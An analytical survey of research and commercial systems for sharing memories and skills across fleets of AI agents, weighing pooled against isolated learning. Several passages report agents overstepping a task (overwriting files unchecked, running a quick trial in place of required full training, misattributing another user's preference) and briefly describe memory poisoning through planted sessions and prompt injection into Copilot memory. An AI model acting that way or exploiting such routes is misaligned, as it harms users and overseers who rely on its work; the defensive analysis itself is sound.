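On the same five families, Yang and colleagues tried a version in which the server wrote one skill per family for all clients, as SkillClaw does for all its users. They compared it only with the personalised version, but their main results include scores for isolated clients that can be added to the comparison. Each client had 41 tasks.

| How the clients learned | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | All three |
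|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20 solved | 20 solved | 16 solved | 56 of 123 |
| Pooled, one common skill per family | 20 solved | 23 solved | 18 solved | 61 of 123 |
| Pooled, a separate library for each client | 24 solved | 27 solved | 23 solved | 74 of 123 |

The common skill brought 5 more solutions than learning alone, while the separate libraries brought 18 more. The families are favourable and the numbers are small, but the pattern fits the bandit calculation in which a store with too wide a scope harms users who differ from the majority. The clients had the same kinds of tasks and differed only in their models. SkillClaw's simulated users all ran the same model, so its experiment could not reveal this problem.

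A fleet may be able to use both a common skill and separate ones. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) combines a skill that applies to every task with specialised skills for particular kinds of task. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Qwen3-32B scored 86.57 percent with the combination, 78.36 percent with only the specialised skills and 76.12 percent with a single skill for all tasks. The paper reports that the combination scored highest in all nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks. The pairings varied tasks and models, not users, but the arrangement could suit a fleet whose members share some of their work.

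The harder problem is deciding which skills suit which user. *P-FedSkill* (Lin, Ji and Ji, 2026) starts with a skill's success rate among the other clients, p, and gives it the same weight as eight attempts by the client itself. The estimate for that client is (8p + s)/(8 + n), where s is the client's number of successes in n attempts. If a skill works 90 percent of the time elsewhere but only twice in eight attempts for this client, the estimate is 57.5 percent. After 10 successes in 40 attempts, it falls to 36 percent. The system lowers the estimate further when there is little evidence, and also takes into account how closely the skill matches the client's tasks, especially those the client has failed.

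P-FedSkill scored highest in a test with five clients on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Averaged over the six settings, P-FedSkill solved 75 percent of tasks, FederatedSkill 65 percent, FedSkillGit (another system for sharing edits) 61 percent, and an agent without learned skills 59 percent. When the tasks were divided evenly among clients, FederatedSkill and FedSkillGit each solved 46.67 percent of airline tasks, compared with 53.33 percent for the agent without skills. These percentages are consistent with a set of 15 tasks, where the difference would be a single task, so the result is weak evidence that pooling did harm. It does show that benefits found on one benchmark may not appear on another.

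### The clearest comparison so far

The experiment in *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates pooling from learning more clearly. Ten clients maintained one common skill document for similar tasks. In each round, three clients proposed a limited number of edits to named rules, and the server merged them into a candidate. All ten clients then scored the candidate on their own validation tasks, and the server published it if the combined score was no lower than before. The final scores came from separate test tasks, which SkillClaw's experiment did not have.

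The comparison covered three models and three datasets: open-domain questions, research-level mathematics and questions about documents. The pooled document beat isolated learning in all nine combinations, by 1.6 to 10.1 points and by 4.3 on average. Isolated clients scored 3.9 points higher on average than models with no skill document, so pooling roughly doubled the benefit of learning. The pooled document fell short of a centralised version, which learned from all the data directly, by a median of 0.8 points.

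Part of the advantage may come from better testing. An isolated client judges an edit only on its own validation tasks, while the pooled document has to pass on everyone's, so an edit that does well by chance is less likely to be accepted. A fleet could also get this benefit by sharing test tasks, even if its members kept separate skills.

How the server combines the edits also matters. In another condition, each client developed a complete document alone, and a model merged all ten at once. On the document questions, the merged document scored below the isolated clients' average for two of the three models and equal to it for the third. Clients can test and correct a merge only if more rounds follow.

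The experiment shows less about how the benefit grows with fleet size. The document settled after five rounds with 10 clients and after nine with 100, because the remaining failures were ones on which clients disagreed. Lan and colleagues measured only the number of rounds in this comparison, so it isn't known whether 100 clients ended up with a better document than 10. The tasks were also questions with checkable answers, whereas SkillClaw's users had long sessions with tools.

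### Privacy and trust

Sharing edits instead of sessions protects users' data fairly well. In FederatedSkill, Yang and colleagues looked for 1,123 sensitive details from the sessions, such as identifiers, and found 5.08 percent of them in the shared edits, compared with 52 percent in an ordinary summary of the same sessions. They also planted six made-up personal details in nine sessions, and none of these details appeared in the edits.

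The same privacy makes dishonesty harder to detect, because the trajectories that could confirm a client's results never leave the client. FederatedSkill's server relies on the task scores that clients report, P-FedSkill's on counts of successes and failures, and FedSkillGit's on validation results. SkillClaw's curator does see the sessions, but researchers have shown that an attacker can poison its skills by planting sessions. Yang and colleagues assume that all clients are trustworthy and leave malicious patches to future work, and none of the comparisons between pooled and isolated learning included a dishonest contributor. The gains were therefore measured only in groups of at most ten honest users.

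## Experiments in which agents look up one another's lessons

SkillClaw's curator merges what many users' agents have learned into one procedure for each type of task. A store can instead keep lessons as separate entries and let each agent fetch a few that seem to fit its task. The search usually relies on an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. The search compares the new task's numbers with those of each lesson and picks the closest lessons. Such a store can hold contradictory lessons, since nobody has to reconcile them before an agent uses one. However, the search can easily return a lesson that is on the right subject but wrong for this user.

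*INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) is an early example, in which agents filter memories, store them in a common pool and retrieve them as they work. *AIM* (2026), a later paper on shared memory, reports that the pool improved the agents' answers to questions. For a fleet, the more important question is how much other users' lessons add to what an agent would have learned from its own user. ShareMem's experiments measured this directly and found an average gain of about two percentage points.

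### How ShareMem moves a lesson between users

ShareMem's curator works in two stages. After a user's session, a language model compares the session with up to five similar lessons from that user's own store, then adds, rewrites or deletes a lesson, or changes nothing. If it makes a change, it compares that change with up to five similar lessons in the shared store and decides separately whether to change that store too. The shared store can stay as it is if it already contains a lesson that is new to the user.

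This keeps the shared store small. In three trials on a coding benchmark, the two-stage store ended with 40, 17 and 1 lessons, and agents using the model Qwen 3.6-27B averaged 69.3 out of 100. When the curator sent every session straight to the shared store, it ended with 67 to 82 lessons and the agents averaged 65.6. A version that could only add lessons accumulated more than 460 in each trial, many of them near-copies, and averaged 65.7. An agent reads at most five lessons, so near-copies can crowd out other advice. The trial that ended with one shared lesson had the highest score across all versions.

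For each task, the search fills the five places with lessons of the closest scope first, whether they come from the user's own store or the shared one. For a task on a particular website, it looks first for lessons about that site, then for lessons about related sites, and then for lessons with a broader scope.

Preferences stay in each user's own store. The agent receives up to ten of its user's preferences at the start and can search for more as it works.

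### What other users' lessons added

Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with a matched version in which each agent had only its own user's lessons and preferences. Both versions limited agents to five lessons, so an agent with access to the shared store could not gain simply by reading more.

The comparison used three benchmarks. Mind2Web tests whether an agent picks the right element and action at each step on recorded web pages. The researchers divided its 252 test tasks among 20 simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks in which agents handle deliveries, travel and local services for 56 users. MemoryCode tests whether an agent's code follows the rules its user set in earlier sessions. The table shows how many points sharing added.

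| Benchmark and measure | Average score with own lessons only | Qwen 3.6-27B | DeepSeek v4-flash | Gemma 4-26B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, correct steps (%) | 43.3 | +4.10 | +3.79 | +2.46 | +2.35 |
| VitaBench 2.0, tasks solved (%) | 22.4 | +2.16 | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.25 |
| MemoryCode, score out of 100 | 67.3 | +2.91 | +0.16 | +1.39 | +0.94 |

All twelve differences are positive but small compared with what agents gained from their own users' histories. On VitaBench, access to the user's preferences raised average success from 7 to 22 percent, while shared lessons added 1.8 points. Sharing also had less effect on reliability, measured as the proportion of VitaBench tasks that an agent solved in all three trials. That proportion rose by 0.65 to 1.95 points for three models and fell by 0.13 points for Gemini.

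The Mind2Web gains come from a setting that strongly favours sharing. The researchers gave all the training examples for each website to one user and all the test tasks for that site to another, so no agent had lessons of its own about the site it was using. They then distributed the same examples and tasks more evenly. Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30 when half of the test tasks had a lesson about the same site in the user's own store, and to −0.13 when 99 percent did.

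This fits the bandit calculation, in which pooling saves an agent only the trials it has not yet made itself. A shared store most helps new users and those taking on unfamiliar work.

### When other people's preferences get in

Hu and colleagues also tested a version that shared preferences as well as lessons. It reserved at least seven of the ten preference places for the user's own entries and filled the rest with other users' preferences. They labelled each preference with the user it came from and instructed the agent to treat only its own user's preferences as binding.

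On average, this version scored 1.5 points below ShareMem on VitaBench and 4.2 points below it on MemoryCode. For three of the four models on MemoryCode, it did worse than sharing nothing, with Gemma losing 6.2 points. Researchers call it negative transfer when experience from elsewhere makes performance worse.

Some of the failures are easy to trace to another user's preferences. One agent ordered a hot milk tea because another user had once ordered it that way, although its own user's memory specified extra ice. It wrongly attributed the choice to its own user's past preference. Another agent booked a business-class ticket to Seoul based on another user's preference, although the task required economy.

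A language model audited failed outputs and confirmed this kind of misuse in 3.5 percent of them on VitaBench and 3.4 percent on MemoryCode, with a rate of 10.7 percent for Gemma on MemoryCode. The true rates may be higher, because the audit counted a case only if three repeated judgments agreed, and nobody measured how many cases the initial screening missed. Other users' preferences probably also caused losses by crowding out the user's own. When the researchers removed the reserved places, an average of fewer than two of the ten preferences belonged to the user, and performance fell further.

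Even a correct lesson can cause negative transfer. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this in agents that serve a whole team from one store. Information that is valid for one user can silently spoil another's result if the agent applies it without considering its scope.

Access rules can prevent some of this. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy Accenture, proposes a private store and a shared one, with a graph that links users, agents and resources to record who may use what. Permissions can differ between users and change over time. A company could use such a graph to keep a lesson drawn from payroll records away from staff who can't open those records.

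Enforcing access rules during the search is safer than asking the agent not to reveal private entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, and checking the owner after retrieval each blocked the leak. *AIM* applies its rules in the search index, so a search can't return another user's private entry.

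Such controls may make agents less useful. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents whose memory is shared by several people, using 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checks. The checks test whether the agent gives useful answers to people entitled to them, withholds information from everyone else, and forgets what a user has asked it to delete. The paper reports that these three goals were consistently in tension across the systems tested.

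An agent may also be allowed to read a lesson that doesn't suit its user. The agent that ordered the hot milk tea, for example, was allowed to read the other user's preference. ShareMem avoids this error only if its curator can tell procedures from preferences.

### Who wrote the lessons

The lessons in the main Mind2Web experiment came from human demonstrations of each task, but a fleet would have to learn mostly from its agents' own sessions, including the bad ones. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by replacing the demonstrations with recordings of agents attempting the same tasks.

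| Share of examples from human demonstrations | Own lessons only (%) | With shared lessons (%) | Gain from sharing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.92 | 46.60 | 4.68 |
| 75% | 42.12 | 44.35 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 41.68 | 44.12 | 2.44 |
| 25% | 40.69 | 41.42 | 0.73 |
| 0% | 40.39 | 40.70 | 0.31 |

Replacing a quarter of the demonstrations halved the benefit of sharing, and replacing all of them nearly eliminated it. This harmed shared lessons more than the users' own, probably because the shared lessons were usually about the site the agent was using. An agent is more likely to act on a mistake in a lesson about the same site than in one about a different site.

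Filtering recovers part of the benefit. In another test, agents started with empty stores and learned only from sessions in which enough of the steps were correct. When at least 90 percent of steps had to be correct, sharing added 2.75 points, even though only about 43 of the 252 sessions qualified. The score of 39.0 percent was still well below the 47.2 percent Qwen reached with shared lessons from human demonstrations. The filter also relied on the benchmark's answers, as did the one on VitaBench, which admitted only fully successful sessions. A deployed fleet rarely has an answer key, so its curator would let in more mistakes.

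*Smarter Together* (Tablan, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) introduced Spark, a shared memory for coding agents, and tested it in a way that relied even more on an answer key. Three models wrote solutions to the 1,000 problems in DS-1000, a data-science benchmark based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the code from 1 to 5. With Spark's recommendations, Qwen3-Coder's average rose from 4.23 to 4.89, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 4.50 to 4.91, and GPT-5-Codex's from 4.78 to 4.83. The small Qwen model overtook the much larger GPT-5-Codex.

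However, Spark's experience was synthetic. GPT-4o, an older model, attempted a problem, read the reference solution, and then wrote hints of the kind a developer might give. The problems appear to have been the same 1,000 used in the test, since the paper mentions no other set and describes no split. If so, the result shows how well models do when given hints from a model that had read the solutions to the same problems. It provides little evidence about whether lessons from one problem help with others.

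Spark also searched about 34,000 pieces of software documentation, and the main scores don't separate the effect of this search from that of the lessons. Three of the six problems that the paper examines closely needed only the documentation. The grades may be unreliable because the grader did not run the code. It gave 3 or less to 23 percent of the benchmark's reference solutions, which a human annotator had accepted as correct. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and Moonsong Labs, the companies behind Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

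Lessons can also come from agents that mostly fail. In *CoMIC*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran small Mistral-7b agents on five sets of long planning puzzles and text games. The agents uploaded their sessions to a larger model, which turned the sessions into guidance for all the agents. Average success rose from 3.0 percent for agents working alone to 6.5 percent with guidance, and to 7.5 percent when a stronger agent based on GPT-4 Turbo also contributed sessions.

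Nearly all of that improvement came from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. On three of the other four sets, guidance based on weak agents' sessions reduced progress, measured as the share of intermediate goals an agent reached. Averaged over those four sets, progress fell from 13.8 to 11.9 percent. Adding the strong agent's sessions raised it to 13.9 percent, about the same as without guidance.

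The comparison also does not isolate the value of peers' experience. The isolated agents kept no lessons from one task to the next, while the connected ones had a larger model reviewing their work and could draw on predefined general rules. The weak agents also could not always use what the strong one contributed. They acknowledged 71 percent of the guidance when it came from agents like themselves, but only 40 percent once the strong agent joined. The system filed guidance by intermediate goal, and the weak agents often broke a task into different goals, so they failed to find it.

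### Lessons from other kinds of work

ShareMem's best results came from lessons about the same website, but some lessons apply more widely. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on six benchmarks, ranging from short contest problems to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, an agent could retrieve three entries from a common pool that excluded everything learned on that benchmark.

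With the pool, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 52.3 percent without it. The gain was 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Coder. For single attempts, which are closer to how people use an agent, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 points.

Entries written as short general lessons improved GPT-5-mini's results by the full 3.7 points, while raw records of commands and results improved them by only 1.1. On two benchmarks, one of command-line tasks and one of machine-learning research, agents did worse with the raw records than with no memory.

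The useful lessons were mostly about how to work. One agent failed to fix a fault in the web framework Django until it received a lesson from a programming contest that recommended writing its own quick test. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the tasks that agents solved only with the pool, specific algorithms accounted for 5.5 percent of the benefit. The rest came from habits such as inspecting files before editing them and making small changes.

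Agents can misapply even sound lessons. One agent working in C++ copied a routine from a project written in R and overwrote existing files without checking their structure. Another had a lesson about confirming that the data and models are in place before a large run, and used it to justify a quick trial instead of the full training that the task required. That lesson was correct, so testing it on its original task would not have revealed the problem.

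Lessons also worked best for the model that produced them. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's own lessons raised its single-attempt score by 2.8 points, while lessons from Qwen3-Coder raised it by 1.3 and lessons from DeepSeek by 0.3. Similarly, in FederatedSkill, a separate library for each client did better than a common text.

*Memory Transfer Learning* mainly compares the pool with having no memory, so most of its results don't show whether agents would have done as well with lessons from the same kind of task. The closest comparison covers three benchmarks, on which GPT-5-mini solved 58.4 percent of tasks without memory and 60.1 percent with ReasoningBank, a system that used 97 lessons from the same benchmark. With 431 lessons from other benchmarks, it solved 63.0 percent. Drawing lessons from a wider range of tasks may therefore help, although the broader store was also more than four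 times as large.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws on a wider range of sources, and tests it on general questions and software repairs. For the general questions, the system's store contained experience from about 7,500 tasks in four other datasets. An agent first attempts the task. Two helper agents, without knowing whether the answer was right, then review the attempt, retrieve relevant experience and give advice. The agent then tries again.

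On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions for general assistants, GPT-4.1's score rose from 55.15 to 61.21 percent, or ten more correct answers. Some of that gain came from reviewing the work and trying again. GPT-4.1 still gained four answers when the researchers removed only the retrieval step, so the other six came from using other agents' experience.

The ten extra answers are also a net figure, since Agent KB corrected 25 of GPT-4.1's errors and introduced 15 new ones. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. Taken at face value, these counts make the trade worthwhile only if a new error does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as an avoided one would have. A new failure on a task the agent used to handle may well do more harm than that to the user.

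### How the gains compare

The largest reported gains come from the experiments that changed the most at once.

| System | Compared with | Reported gain | What else changed or helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareMem (Hu and colleagues) | The same agent with its own user's lessons | 0.2 to 4.1 points | An answer key or human demonstrations on two of the three benchmarks |
| Memory Transfer Learning (Kim and colleagues) | The same agent without lessons | 1.2 to 2.0 points for one attempt, 1.8 to 3.7 for three | The comparison agent had no lessons of its own |
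| Agent KB (Tang and colleagues) | One attempt without advice | 6.1 to 6.7 points on GAIA | A review and a second attempt |
| CoMIC (Wang and colleagues) | An agent that kept no lessons between tasks | 3.5 to 4.5 points | A larger model as curator, and predefined rules |
| Spark (Tablan and colleagues) | The same model without recommendations | 0.05 to 0.66 on a scale of 1 to 5 | Documentation search, and hints written with the answers in view |

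Without the second attempt's contribution, Agent KB's gain is about 3.6 points, which is within ShareMem's range. ShareMem's average gain across all models and benchmarks is 2.1 points, about half the 4.3 points that FedSkillGit's shared document gained over isolated learning. FedSkillGit's clients all did similar tasks and tested each edit together, while ShareMem's users did varied tasks and had no joint test.

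It is unclear whether these gains will last as models improve. In Spark's test, the strongest model gained least, partly because it had little room to improve. But on software repairs with Agent KB, GPT-4.1 gained 4.0 points and the smaller Qwen-3 32B only 2.3, possibly because a more capable model makes better use of advice. Training is likely to give better models good working habits, but it can't supply the build order in a private repository. Lessons about particular projects and websites should therefore stay useful longer than general advice.

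Borrowed lessons help most when the user's own agent has not done the task before and the agent that supplied the lessons did it well. They add almost nothing when the user's agent already has its own lessons about the same site, or when they come from unfiltered attempts by agents no better than the one reading them. They do harm when they carry one user's preferences over to another user, or when an agent applies a routine outside the routine's scope.

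These outcomes differ in severity as well as likelihood. In ShareMem's tests, honest lessons that a user didn't need lowered scores by 0.13 points, while sharing preferences lowered MemoryCode scores by an average of 2.9 points compared with sharing nothing. A designer who is unsure whether users need one another's procedures can therefore share them with little risk, if the curator reliably removes the preferences first.

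## Shared memory in commercial coding and enterprise agents

In 2026, GitHub, Anthropic, Tencent, Salesforce and Mozilla.ai each released a way for agents to use what other agents have learned. The code editor Cursor instead retrains its model on users' behaviour. GitHub has published the best evidence, including two randomised tests on developers' everyday work. Memory made its agents somewhat more useful in both tests, but neither shows how much of the benefit came from other people's sessions.

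### How Copilot Memory stores a fact

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, and its assistant, Copilot, includes several agents. One writes code, one reviews changes that developers propose, and one works from the command line. All of them use Copilot Memory. An agent that notices something likely to matter in later tasks can save it as a memory with four fields. In an example from GitHub's *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, the review agent sees a developer raise a version number in three files at once and saves this:

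| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the version number in step |
| Fact | The number must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation |
| Citations | The line in each of the three files where the number appears |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection between client and server or cause subtle bugs |

When any of the agents starts a new session in that repository, its prompt includes the most recent memories. If the agent is about to change the number in one file, its prompt already mentions the other two. If an inexperienced developer changes only one, the review agent can point out the omission. Selecting memories by date is simple, but a burst of trivial new ones can push out a useful old one. GitHub planned to add search later.

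GitHub considered using a curator to merge duplicates and settle conflicts, as SkillClaw does, but decided against it, partly because of the cost at its scale. Developers also work on several versions of a program (branches) at once, and a convention in one branch may be wrong in another or belong to abandoned work. A curator would have trouble finding one answer that suits every branch.

An agent therefore checks a memory when it reads it, by opening the cited lines in its own branch. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent is instructed to save a corrected version. If the lines support the memory and the memory proves useful, the agent is instructed to save it again, which renews its date. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub measured no significant delay.

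Colleagues' agents can read a memory without anyone approving it first, so it is important that agents verify each memory. The design GitHub described relies on a prompt to make the agent do this, but agents don't always follow prompts. A prompt therefore can't guarantee what GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) promises, that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context.

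Copilot saves a fact about a repository only when the person who started the task has permission to change the code there, and it uses the fact only in tasks on the same repository. People without that permission can't save facts directly. However, a trusted developer's agent may read a bug report written by one of them, and a prompt injection in that report could exploit the developer's permission to save a fact.

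A memory expires after 28 days without use. According to GitHub's documentation, this period may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the memory. Expiry therefore removes unused memories, but not necessarily wrong ones. Agents would use the reversed build order every day, for example, so it could stay in the store as long as its citations seemed to support it.

GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Copilot Memory to all paying customers in January and had turned it on by default for individual subscribers by early March. Companies still have to enable it themselves. In May, GitHub added personal preferences, such as a user's favoured style for describing changes. These apply across a user's repositories but not in colleagues' sessions, a separation that ShareMem's results support. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes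 a permission prompt that tells users whether a new memory will be visible only to them or to everyone working on the repository. Repository administrators also gained a switch that stops Copilot from reading or adding facts but doesn't delete existing ones. In June, GitHub extended preferences to company accounts and gave administrators tools to export them or delete them in bulk (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). In August, GitHub (2026) brought memory to chat sessions in JetBrains programming tools.

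### What GitHub's tests measured

A coding agent delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can merge into the program or reject. In GitHub's randomised test, developers merged 90 percent of pull requests from agents with memory and 83 percent from agents without it. In the test of the review agent, 77 percent of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75 percent without. If memory had no effect, each difference would be this large by chance less than once in 100,000 tests (p < 0.00001 for both).

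GitHub published no sample sizes or margins of error, but the p-values allow a rough estimate of the sample sizes. In the usual comparison of two proportions, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1−p)/n), where p is the average rate and n is the number of observations in each group. A p-value of 0.00001 requires a difference of about 4.4 standard errors. If the groups were equal in size, that means at least 930 pull requests in each group of the first test and about 18,000 pieces of feedback in each group of the second.

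This estimate treats every pull request as independent. Pull requests from the same developer or repository tend to succeed or fail together, and ignoring this makes p-values too small. GitHub doesn't report whether it randomised sessions, users or repositories.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points. Even trying 100 measures and reporting the best one would produce a p-value this small by chance only about 0.1 percent of the time. But a company's summary can't rule out that other measures got worse, such as costs or the number of defects developers found after merging. A merge reflects what a developer thought at the time. For example, an agent that followed the reversed build order would have reported a successful build, and its user might well have merged the change.

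The comparison group had no memory. Agents with memory could draw on both their own user's earlier sessions and those of colleagues, so the seven-point difference measures the value of memory as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Pooling can contribute much less than memory as a whole. In ShareMem's test on VitaBench, for example, most of the gain came from the user's own preferences. Pooling may do more for Copilot, because colleagues who work on the same repository repeatedly encounter the same facts.

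GitHub also ran an offline test with old pull requests. Agents first filled the store by working through earlier tasks in each repository. GitHub deliberately included too many memories from abandoned branches to make the store noisier than normal. Memory still raised the review agent's precision, the share of its comments that were right, by 3 percent, and its recall, the share of real problems it found, by 4 percent. These are probably percentage points, since GitHub also calls the rise from 83 to 90 percent a 7 percent increase. The result suggests that checking citations handles abandoned work reasonably well, though a run with a clean store would have shown how much the noise reduced these gains.

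In another test, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. Agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case. GitHub doesn't say how many cases there were, which matters because the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent after 30 cases without a failure, or about 1 percent after 300. These were also the easiest false memories to catch, because opening the cited file was enough to expose them.

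### What a citation can confirm

Citations work best when an agent can verify the memory by reading the code. If a memory gives the naming pattern for log files, the agent can check the line that sets the name. A memory that version numbers must match is harder to verify, because three matching lines show only that the numbers agree today.

The build order is harder still. A careful agent could work out the right order from the project's scripts, which may show that `build` reads files that `generate` writes. But a lesson that reversed the order could cite the same two scripts, and an agent that checked only that they exist and are relevant would find no contradiction.

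Advice on how to work, including the habits that transferred best in Kim and colleagues' experiments, cannot be verified by citing code in a repository. Judging a habit requires comparing results with and without it over many tasks, as SkillClaw's overnight test tries to do. GitHub similarly distinguishes personal preferences from facts about code. The citations for a preference may be quotations from the user, and Copilot has to judge whether the preference still applies. The success of citation checking is therefore a reason to trust stored facts about code, but not stored general advice.

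### Anthropic's stores and "dreaming"

Anthropic sells developers the components for building a memory store and lets them set most of the rules. Its memory service, launched in April 2026, presents each store as a folder of text files, which the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, for example one each for the company's standards, the project and the user. If the company store is read-only, the file system rejects any attempt to change it, even when an attacker has tricked the agent. Copilot's check, by contrast, works only if the agent cooperates.

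When two programs update the same memory, one could overwrite the other's work. To prevent this, Anthropic lets a program include with its update a fingerprint of the text it read. The update fails if the text has since changed. This keeps both contributions but doesn't show which of two contradictory notes is right.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions of each memory for at least 30 days, and recent versions of a current memory for longer. To undo an edit, a developer fetches the old text and writes it back. If one bad session changed 50 memories, someone has to do this for each one or write a program to do it. Older versions may be gone, so a mistake discovered after two months could be hard to trace. Memories do not expire automatically, and Anthropic advises developers to prune them. A store that reaches 10,000 memories accepts no new ones.

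Dreaming, which followed in May and was still a research preview in November, automates some of that pruning. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how a model reads one store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding new lessons. This takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The original store doesn't change, so a developer can inspect the new one before adopting or deleting it. A program could also adopt the new store without review, or attach it to a small share of sessions before the rest.

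A fleet of a thousand instances with ten sessions a day each produces 10,000 sessions, so one dream covers at most 1 percent of a day's work. Which mistakes look common therefore depends on which sessions are chosen. When entries conflict, dreaming keeps the latest value. That is sensible when somebody has renamed a folder, but it would replace the correct build order with the reversed one if the reversed one were newer. Dreaming doesn't try both versions on the day's tasks, as SkillClaw would, so a developer who skips the review has little protection against a confidently stated mistake.

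The evidence for these products comes from customers. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests at Harvey, a legal technology company, whose agents used dreaming to remember workarounds for file types and particular tools. Anthropic reports no baseline, number of tasks or control group, and it isn't clear whether the earlier agents had ordinary memory or none. A completion rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the starting rate was at most about 17 percent.

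Agents that fail five out of six tasks may be missing a single fact that all the failed tasks require, much like SkillClaw's agents in the report-saving test. An agent that already completes 80 percent of its tasks could complete at most a quarter more. Harvey's figure is a single uncontrolled result from a setting with unusual room for improvement, so it is very weak evidence of what another company would gain. Anthropic also reports that memory cut first-pass errors by 97 percent at the online retailer Rakuten and sped up document checks by 30 percent at Wisedocs, again without describing how either company measured this.

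### Team memory at Tencent and Salesforce

Tencent released Team Memory in August 2026. It holds conversation histories, skills, a wiki built from a team's documents, and a map of the dependencies within the team's code. New items are private until their owner shares them with the whole team, with chosen people or agents, or with a single agent. Skills go through a review before the team shares them. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) adds that each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history.

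Developers raised an objection within hours of the launch. Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that Tencent documents who may read a memory but describes no process for correcting or expiring a wrong one that other agents have already used. Tencent also doesn't explain what happens when two agents' memories disagree. One developer, Austin Green, asked whose memory takes precedence if two colleagues' agents write contradictory facts about the same part of a program. He also pointed out that a stale entry reaches people who never saw the session it came from.

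The objection is stronger for conversations and skills than for the code map and the wiki. A team can rebuild the code map from the current code and the wiki from the current documents, but it has no similar source for checking conversations and skills. Tencent does have data that a correction process could use, because a usage history could show which agents read a bad memory and whose work needs to be reviewed. Deleting the memory wouldn't reveal that. But each team would have to work out the procedure itself.

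Tencent has published one test result, a rise from 48 to 76 percent on its own benchmark. The benchmark measures whether an agent correctly applies what it knows about one user after long use, so the result isn't evidence about shared memory.

Salesforce, which makes customer relationship management software, announced Agent Memory on December 3, 2026. The company's release, republished by Targeted News Service, describes shared infrastructure for businesses with hundreds or thousands of agents. According to *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026), the product captures information from interactions among agents, employees and customers. For example, if a customer tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent could later use this to plan a campaign. A companion product, Agent Identity, limits what each agent can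 do, such as by letting it draft an email but not send it.

The customer's plan is a fact about the world outside the company, so no file can confirm it. Suppose the customer said that the business might expand and the agent recorded that it would. Access rules don't help, because the marketing agent is allowed to read that memory. The mistake lasts until somebody asks the customer again. Such facts also go out of date without any sign, whereas a change in code can break a citation.

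### Mozilla.ai's public store

Mozilla.ai's cq has the widest intended scope, a public store open to agents from any company. It is modeled on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Mozilla.ai's announcement, *cq* (2026), reports that monthly questions on the site fell from a peak of more than 200,000 to 3,862 in December 2025, as programmers turned to AI. Agents now run into the same problems separately and have no common place to record the answers.

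An agent with cq searches the store before it begins unfamiliar work. In Mozilla.ai's example, it learns that the payment service Stripe returns a success code for some rejected requests and puts the error in the body of the reply. The agent can then handle the error correctly the first time. This fact suits a public store because it applies to every company that uses Stripe.

Each entry contains a summary, an explanation, a recommended action and a record of who proposed and approved the entry. Confidence starts at 0.5 and rises as agents confirm the entry. Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* document gives more weight to confirmations from three agents at three independent organisations than to confirmations from 800 agents at two. 800 agents with the same machines and habits can easily share one mistake. The design also records which family of models each confirmation came from. Agents can flag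 an entry as wrong or stale, and entries that nobody searches for or confirms drop out after a set period.

A person must approve an entry before it moves from one user's machine to an organisation's store. This is the strictest control among the five products and probably the hardest to scale. If 1% of a fleet's 10,000 daily sessions produced a proposal, and each proposal took five minutes to review, the work would take more than eight hours a day. A reviewer who only reads the proposals could also approve the reversed build order, because it looks as plausible as the correct one.

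When the hosted version launched, only Mozilla.ai could add entries to the public store. In August 2026, the project's *cq* page still listed community nominations as a plan, and in November the design document still placed the public tier outside the prototype. The rules for weighing confirmations from many organisations have therefore not been tested on submissions from many strangers, some of whom might be dishonest.

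### The five products compared

| Product | Scope | Who writes | Who approves | Expiry | Undo | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Memory (GitHub) | One repository for facts, one user for preferences | Agents working for people who can change the code | Nobody in advance; the reading agent checks citations | After 28 days without use | Owners delete facts; agents save corrections | Two randomised tests, an offline test and a test with false memories |
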